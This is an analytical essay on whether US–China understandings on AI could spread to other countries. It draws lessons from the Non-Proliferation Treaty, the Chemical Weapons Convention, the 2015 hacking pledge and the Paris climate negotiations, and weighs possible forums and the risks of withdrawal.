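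The countries are also arguing over distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

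American officials treat distillation as evidence that China can't be trusted, but it also weakens the case against restraint. One official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, Chinese companies depend on American models to keep up, and an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States would lose less of its lead by holding back than Bessent's warnings imply. However, people familiar with the Chinese companies called distillation only one factor among several, and a company that had caught up would no longer need it.

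### Three security agreements that spread

Military rivals have sometimes restrained themselves and then persuaded others to do the same. In the three cases below, the United States and its main rival of the time agreed on terms that many other countries later adopted.

| Bilateral step | Wider text | Time between them | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature 1 July 1968 | 10 months | The two central articles |
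| US–Soviet chemical weapons accord, 1 June 1990 | Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature 13 January 1993 | 2 years 7 months | Destruction of stocks under inspection |
| Obama–Xi pledge on commercial hacking, 25 September 2015 | G20 leaders' communiqué, 16 November 2015 | 7 weeks | The pledge, almost word for word |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave identical drafts of a treaty to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The first two articles barred states with nuclear weapons from passing them on and other states from acquiring them. These articles reached the final treaty almost unchanged. The third article, on inspections, was blank because the two governments had not yet agreed on it.

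They filled it in when they submitted new identical drafts in January 1968. By then other countries had won changes, including a promise by all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, firmer rights to civilian nuclear energy, and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. The treaty took effect in March 1970 and now has about 190 parties. China and France stayed out until 1992, and India has never joined.

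This sequence closely resembles the one before the Paris Agreement. Two rivals supplied wording that both could accept, other governments changed the bargain, and a forum already existed. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961.

However, the superpowers gave up very little to each other. Both kept their nuclear weapons and benefited if fewer countries had them, so even a government worried mainly about its rival gaining more could sign. The main American sacrifice was a plan for a nuclear-armed fleet shared with its European allies, which the Soviet Union had strongly opposed.

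An AI agreement on the same pattern would not restrict competition between the US and China, but would try to keep dangerous models away from everyone else. Bessent's interest in "nonstate actors" points toward this kind of agreement. So does Campbell's (2026) argument in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping slowdown is unlikely but there is an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one, because a government can guard a few thousand warheads more easily than a file that fits on a portable drive.

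### The Chemical Weapons Convention

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev went further in June 1990. They agreed that both countries would stop making chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The Soviet Union had declared about 40,000 tonnes. Inspectors from each side would watch the other destroy its weapons. The two leaders also promised to help complete a worldwide chemical weapons convention, which governments had been negotiating in Geneva through the 1980s.

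The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons under international inspection. It also lets international inspectors do less where two countries already check each other under their own agreement, a provision that clearly fits the 1990 US–Soviet accord.

The superpowers had wanted to keep 500 tonnes each until enough other countries had joined, but many governments considered this a privilege for the two largest owners, and Bush dropped the idea in 1991. The bilateral accord never came into force, but Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under the Convention. A deal between rivals can evidently advance a wider agreement even if the deal itself never takes effect.

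The two countries were giving up chemical weapons, which neither expected to decide a war. Protective suits limited the weapons' effect on trained soldiers, and both countries had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Iraq's use of gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had also made a ban more urgent. Inspectors could verify the agreement by counting shells and weighing barrels, but they can't measure an AI model's abilities that way.

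Even so, inspection did not catch everything. While Gorbachev's government was negotiating, Soviet scientists were secretly developing the Novichoks, a new family of nerve agents. Vil Mirzayanov, one of the programme's chemists, made this public in 1992 and was arrested. The Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but Scher points out that no member has ever used this right. For AI, this supports giving whistleblowers real protection, and suggests that a treaty right to inspect may achieve little if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

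### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, the day they issued their second joint statement on climate, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Seven weeks later the G20 leaders, meeting in Turkey, declared that no country should do so. Both texts use the phrase "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" to describe the theft they rule out.

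This is the closest of the three cases to AI, because it concerned software, private companies and activity that is hard to see. The pledge was also narrow, leaving both governments free to steal each other's military and diplomatic secrets for national security. The United States gave up almost nothing, since it said that it did not steal for its companies anyway. China had more to lose by refusing, because American officials had signaled before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions.

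Chinese hacking of American companies did fall. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the intrusions it could see had dropped sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges against the five officers and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may have reduced the hacking as much as the pledge did. In November 2018 a senior official at America's National Security Agency said that China was violating the pledge, and the following month the United States charged two Chinese citizens over a long hacking campaign. China denied the accusations.

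The pledge provided for regular meetings between ministers and for help with investigations, but it gave no independent body access to the evidence or the job of deciding who was right. The G20 did not add one. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and even then they may disagree about whether the thief worked for a government and who benefited from the stolen files.

A decade later, the pledge's wording does little to settle the dispute over distillation. The pledge covers theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, but American agencies are accusing companies, and Beijing doesn't accept that distillation is theft. A promise to keep AI "under human control" could spread through the G20 as quickly as the pledge did. Without a better way to check compliance, the two governments would probably argue about whether either had kept it.

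## Whether other countries would join, and stay

The G20 adopted the hacking pledge within seven weeks, partly because it required little of most members. A worldwide AI agreement would require much more of governments that had no part in writing it. In the climate talks, the United States and China twice reached an agreement in private before other governments saw it. Those governments refused to adopt the first in 2009 but welcomed the second in 2014.

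### The text that Copenhagen refused

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was meant to produce a new climate treaty. By that autumn the Danish hosts had realised they could not get a binding one, because developing countries would not accept binding commitments and the United States would not accept them alone. Todd Stern told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that the Danes drafted political commitments instead and showed them to forty or fifty countries shortly before the conference.

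On the second or third day, somebody leaked the Danish hosts' draft. The parties to the climate talks customarily write their own texts, and Stern called the idea of the hosts drafting one "just heretical". Many developing countries had not known about the earlier meetings. For more than a week the Danes tried to gather about thirty countries to repair the damage, but the developing countries mostly stayed away.

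The Copenhagen Accord took shape in the last 24 hours of the summit. At eleven on Thursday night, the Danes brought together leaders from around thirty countries, who worked until about three in the morning and started again at eight. By Friday afternoon they were stuck, and Barack Obama went looking for the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao. He found Wen with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, walked in unannounced and asked to join them.

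In less than an hour, the five countries settled two points that China had resisted. Developing countries would submit their pledges to the UN instead of just announcing them at home, and would let others examine their progress through "international consultations and analysis". Stern believed this broke the deadlock.

The full conference then refused to adopt the accord. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so a handful of objectors, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, could block it. The conference only "took note" of the text, which at least kept the accord from being abandoned. Eckersley writes that the objectors were protesting against a spectacular departure from the normal process, and that many governments and observers saw the accord as a self-interested bargain among large emitters. The accord's drafters had added concessions for vulnerable countries before presenting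 it, but these did not win over the objectors.

### Why the 2014 announcement was welcome

Eckersley argues that the 2014 announcement drew less criticism than the 2009 Copenhagen text because Obama and Xi Jinping spoke only for their own countries, while the five countries in Copenhagen wrote a text for everyone. She adds that both governments, and China especially, had learned from the criticism of 2009. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because Obama and Xi also kept their talks secret and hardly anyone complained.

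Stern doesn't compare the two episodes, but his account suggests that timing mattered too. On the last night in Copenhagen, delegates had to choose between the accord and nothing. After the 2014 announcement, governments had thirteen months to decide, and the phrase about national circumstances entered the UN texts only because they chose to use it at Lima.

The Copenhagen method did partly work, however. Governments formally adopted most of the accord's contents in Cancún a year later, including the new reviews and the goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries. But the bad procedure delayed adoption by a year and lost them a lot of goodwill. A year is a long delay for AI, since companies may release several new models in that time.

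The United States and China could therefore probably announce limits on their own AI without offending anyone. They would take a larger risk if they wrote guardrails and then tried to "roll those out to the world", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in May 2026. Smaller states already worry that a few countries will settle the rules of AI without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two powers can draft rules for everyone, at least if others can change the draft.

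### Where an AI understanding could go

In 2014 the UN talks already had a mandate from the Durban conference to finish an agreement by 2015. Four international efforts on AI could conceivably take up a US–China understanding, but none has a similar mandate.

The UN has the widest membership. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandates. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and write an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue, which has no power to adopt rules, brings governments, companies and campaigners together for up to two days a year "to discuss international cooperation".

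Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's technology office (UN ODET), lists four points on which the chairs saw agreement, none of which would limit what a company may build. The chairs reported agreement that AI could help development, that poorer countries lack the means to benefit from it, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

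The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

This is the closest any AI forum comes to the Durban mandate, but it falls far short because Durban called for an outcome with legal force, while the Dialogue's chairs need only produce material for further discussion. At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. If it gave governments a mandate to negotiate and the talks took four years, as they did after Durban, they would finish in 2031 or 2032.

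American opposition makes such a mandate unlikely for now. The Assembly created both bodies by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's role. It lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States still sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva.

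Neither UN body may deal with military AI, so neither could take up the two countries' 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons, which is the best wording they have produced, or anything they agreed in Shenzhen about military decisions. A promise to test commercial models or share warnings about them would fit the Dialogue much better.

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, are more flexible because the host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. They aren't based on a treaty, and their declarations don't bind anyone. Perlo notes that the United States and Britain declined to sign even the "watery" declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA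 à Genève* (2026). Trump and Xi could easily present pledges there and invite others to match them, but nobody would be responsible for turning the pledges into an agreement.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has a binding AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the European Union and the United States under Biden signed it. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national security and sets no limits on the development of frontier models. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only if the parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

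China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no limits on AI and no deadline for negotiating any.

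Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among WAICO's founders, but no Western country has joined. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that some experts at a discussion a week after the signing called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African members. That criticism seems unfair, since *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African countries among the 29 members.

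| Forum | Members | Next step | Powers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | New York, May 2027 | Discussion and "common understandings" | Takes part but objects to it | Takes part |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Geneva, June 2027 | Voluntary declarations | Takes part | Takes part |
| Council of Europe treaty | European states and others that join | More ratifications | Binding duties on human rights | Signed in 2024 | Outside |
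| WAICO | 29 founders | Setting up in Shanghai | Promoting cooperation | Outside | Founder and host |

The UN process might need a US–China understanding. The experts at the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. They also thought American involvement would improve any forum's chances. The organisers withheld the experts' names, and their view is an informed guess, but it fits what happened at Lima, where governments were stuck until they borrowed a sentence from the two presidents.

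The UN General Assembly can also adopt a phrase without waiting for a treaty. In 2024 it adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, an American one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one in July on helping developing countries build up their own AI. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. The resolutions aren't binding, but they show that the two governments could spread common wording through the UN within months if they wanted to.

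### Whose participation an agreement would need

Most of the emissions that the Paris Agreement had to cover came from outside the United States and China. AI development is much more concentrated. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN panel's first report estimated each country's share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The table compares those shares with Milkoreit's figures for emissions in 2015.

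| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Left if the US leaves | Left if China leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 2015 | 13% | 25% | 62% | 87% | 75% |
| Power of the largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 85% |

The computing figures are rough. They match those in a spring 2025 study whose sample covered, by its own estimate, only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Counts of models show a similar pattern. Stanford's AI Index attributed 40 notable models in 2024 to American institutions, 15 to Chinese ones and 3 to European ones. The "notable" category includes more than frontier models, so the combined American and Chinese share of frontier models is probably even higher.

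Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to AI as they do to emissions. If that is right, an agreement on the most capable models could, unlike a climate agreement, start with two members.

A country's share of the world's computing power is a poor guide to whether an agreement needs that country. The United States could meet Milkoreit's threshold of 55 per cent without China, but American restraint alone would not be enough, because Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download. A country with 1 per cent of the world's computing power could do the same once it had a sufficiently capable model.

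Countries outside the agreement would find it easier every year to train powerful models. One estimate from 2024 is that better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four, even if the chips didn't improve. France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi already publish open-weight models. Two governments might therefore be enough to control the most dangerous models at first, but they would need more partners the longer they kept the limits. The limits would also give developers elsewhere time to catch up, much as a carbon tax in one country can shift steelmaking to another.

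The chip supply chain gives a few other countries a great deal of influence. Besides Taiwan and the Netherlands, the industry depends on South Korea, whose companies make most of the fast memory in AI processors, and on Japan, which supplies equipment and chemicals. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, it needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to add similar controls, and both did in 2023. An agreement that tracked new chips could work if perhaps half a dozen governments joined, far fewer than the 55 needed for the Paris Agreement to take effect.

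Many of these governments already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. China would have little reason to trust this group to police an agreement. Some experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues fear that Pax Silica and WAICO will divide the world into two camps, but Kazakhstan has joined both, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

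An agreement to prevent misuse would need the widest membership. Criminals can run an open model on rented computers in any country, and illegal resellers can offer access to American models from places where American police have no authority. Preventing AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons would also depend on the companies that make DNA to order, which operate in many countries. Washington and Beijing could make dangerous models scarcer by agreement, but they couldn't enforce the law in other countries.

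Other governments would probably ask for something in return for joining. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and regulation) first, while most other groups put safety first. Climate negotiators faced similar demands for money.

The United States and China have AI models and computing power that other countries want. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica sought reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the US government held back Claude Fable 5. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries access to civilian nuclear energy in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to tested models and computing power to countries that control the release of dangerous models.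 But each power would worry that the other was using such offers to win allies.

### America's first departure from Paris

A month after Donald Trump's first election, Preston (2016), in *China's chance for climate leadership*, was certain that the United States would return to a "negative or passive stance" in the climate talks. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw the country from the Paris Agreement. The agreement's rules delayed the departure until November 2020, so American diplomats continued to negotiate its details for most of his term.

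No other country followed the United States in withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. In July 2017 the other members of the G20 called the agreement "irreversible". Nicaragua and Syria joined that autumn. At the Katowice conference in 2018, governments adopted most of the rules for reporting and review.

But no country took over the American role. Eckersley, whose account ends in 2018, writes that China reaffirmed its commitment and kept funding climate projects in developing countries, but did not try to fill the gap. Its negotiators were as defensive about the new rules as before Paris. At Katowice, the United States joined Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in refusing to welcome a scientific report on the 1.5°C limit, and China did not speak up for that limit.

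The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement hurt climate funding more than it hurt membership. Obama had paid only $1 billion of his pledge to the Green Climate Fund when he left office, and Trump stopped the rest. Other governments had less trouble setting new targets without the United States. Xi promised carbon neutrality in September 2020, weeks before the American departure took effect, and within about five weeks Japan and South Korea had both promised to become carbon neutral by 2050.

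### The climate statements of 2021 and 2023

Joe Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement in February 2021. That November, the United States and China returned to the method of 2014 and issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference, days before it ended. They agreed to set up a working group, and China said it would write a national plan to control methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that its targets had not covered.

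The working group was slow to start. In August 2022 China suspended its climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Three months later, Biden and Xi agreed to resume them. China never threatened to leave the Paris Agreement over the visit, so the dispute interrupted bilateral cooperation without weakening the wider agreement.

In the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, issued about two weeks before the Dubai conference, the two governments supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also said that their 2035 targets would cover their whole economies and all greenhouse gases. The Dubai decision called on all countries to contribute to the tripling and encouraged them to set the same kind of target. The G20 had already endorsed the tripling goal, so little of the credit for it belongs to the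 statement. The language on targets is a better example of other countries adopting something the two had agreed on first.

China also kept this promise after the partnership ended. Biden filed an American target for 2035 in December 2024, and Trump abandoned it a month later. In September 2025 China announced a target that covered its whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as it had promised, although the planned cut was small. China had its own reasons to keep the promise, and the American government was no longer pressing it to go further.

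### The second departure

Trump ordered another withdrawal from Paris on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The initial three-year wait had passed, so the United States left a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered a withdrawal from the Climate Convention. A country leaves the Convention one year after the UN receives its notice, so in December 2026 the United States is still formally a party.

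Biden was able to return to the Paris Agreement by sending a letter. A future president might find it harder to rejoin the Convention, because lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still count.

The Paris Agreement has been in force for just over ten years. The United States has formally belonged for about nine of them, but for more than half of the decade its president had either said he would withdraw the country or already done so.

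No other country had left the Paris Agreement when the second American withdrawal took effect. But more than nine in ten countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, though many filed them later that year. The United States sent no official delegation to the Belém conference that November. Governments reached a decision without it, but left out the plan more than eighty countries wanted for moving away from fossil fuels. Oil producers would have resisted that plan anyway, so it is hard to know how much the American absence mattered.

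### Whether an AI agreement could lose a main member

The Paris Agreement might survive an American departure much more easily than an AI agreement would. On the emissions figures above, the remaining members of Paris still accounted for 87 per cent of emissions. Without the United States, the members of an AI agreement would have about a quarter of the computing power in the largest supercomputers. If China left, the members would keep 85 per cent of that computing power but lose the government with authority over most of the leading open-weight models.

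The remaining power would also have less reason to stay than China did. China kept building solar panels after 2017 because they were cheap, reduced pollution and sold well abroad. But a country that gains from restraint on AI only when its rival also holds back would soon abandon it too. The earlier example of a shared disaster suggests that fear of losing control of AI would not change this.

Security agreements have often broken down in this way. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021, saying it had no guarantee that America's allies wouldn't pass their photographs to the United States. The treaty still has more than thirty members, but it has lost the two countries it was mainly meant to reassure. Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 nuclear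 deal for about a year after Trump abandoned it, then began to exceed them.

An AI understanding would probably be easier to leave than either of those. Parallel pledges have no notice period, and a new American president could drop one on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed just as easily.

Whether an agreement would survive the departure of the United States or China depends on what its members have promised. A country that tests its own models for dangerous abilities is safer whatever its rival does, and governments that have agreed on how to describe an AI incident can keep warning each other. These are promises a country might keep for its own sake, like China's promise to peak its emissions. A limit on the pace of development would probably not last long if either the United States or China left.

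American states could also keep part of an agreement going. On the day of Trump's 2017 announcement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance to uphold the Paris goals, and states with more than half of the American population eventually joined. California would matter even more for AI because most of the leading American developers are based there. Tanner and colleagues mention that the state already requires public reporting on several kinds of AI risk and has worked with New York on a common definition of an incident. But a state can't negotiate with Beijing or control exports, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

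If an AI agreement had more members, a country that left could rejoin it later. Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office because the other members had kept it running and finished most of its rules. A bilateral understanding between the United States and China would leave nothing to rejoin once either abandoned it. Other governments can't replace American or Chinese restraint, but they could keep the testing rules, the reporting system and the staff in place for a later president.

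Members could also slow withdrawal, as the Paris Agreement's rules did in Trump's first term. A long notice period would be harder to accept in an AI agreement, because a government that feared its rival was cheating would want to respond at once. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and some frontier models take longer than that to train.
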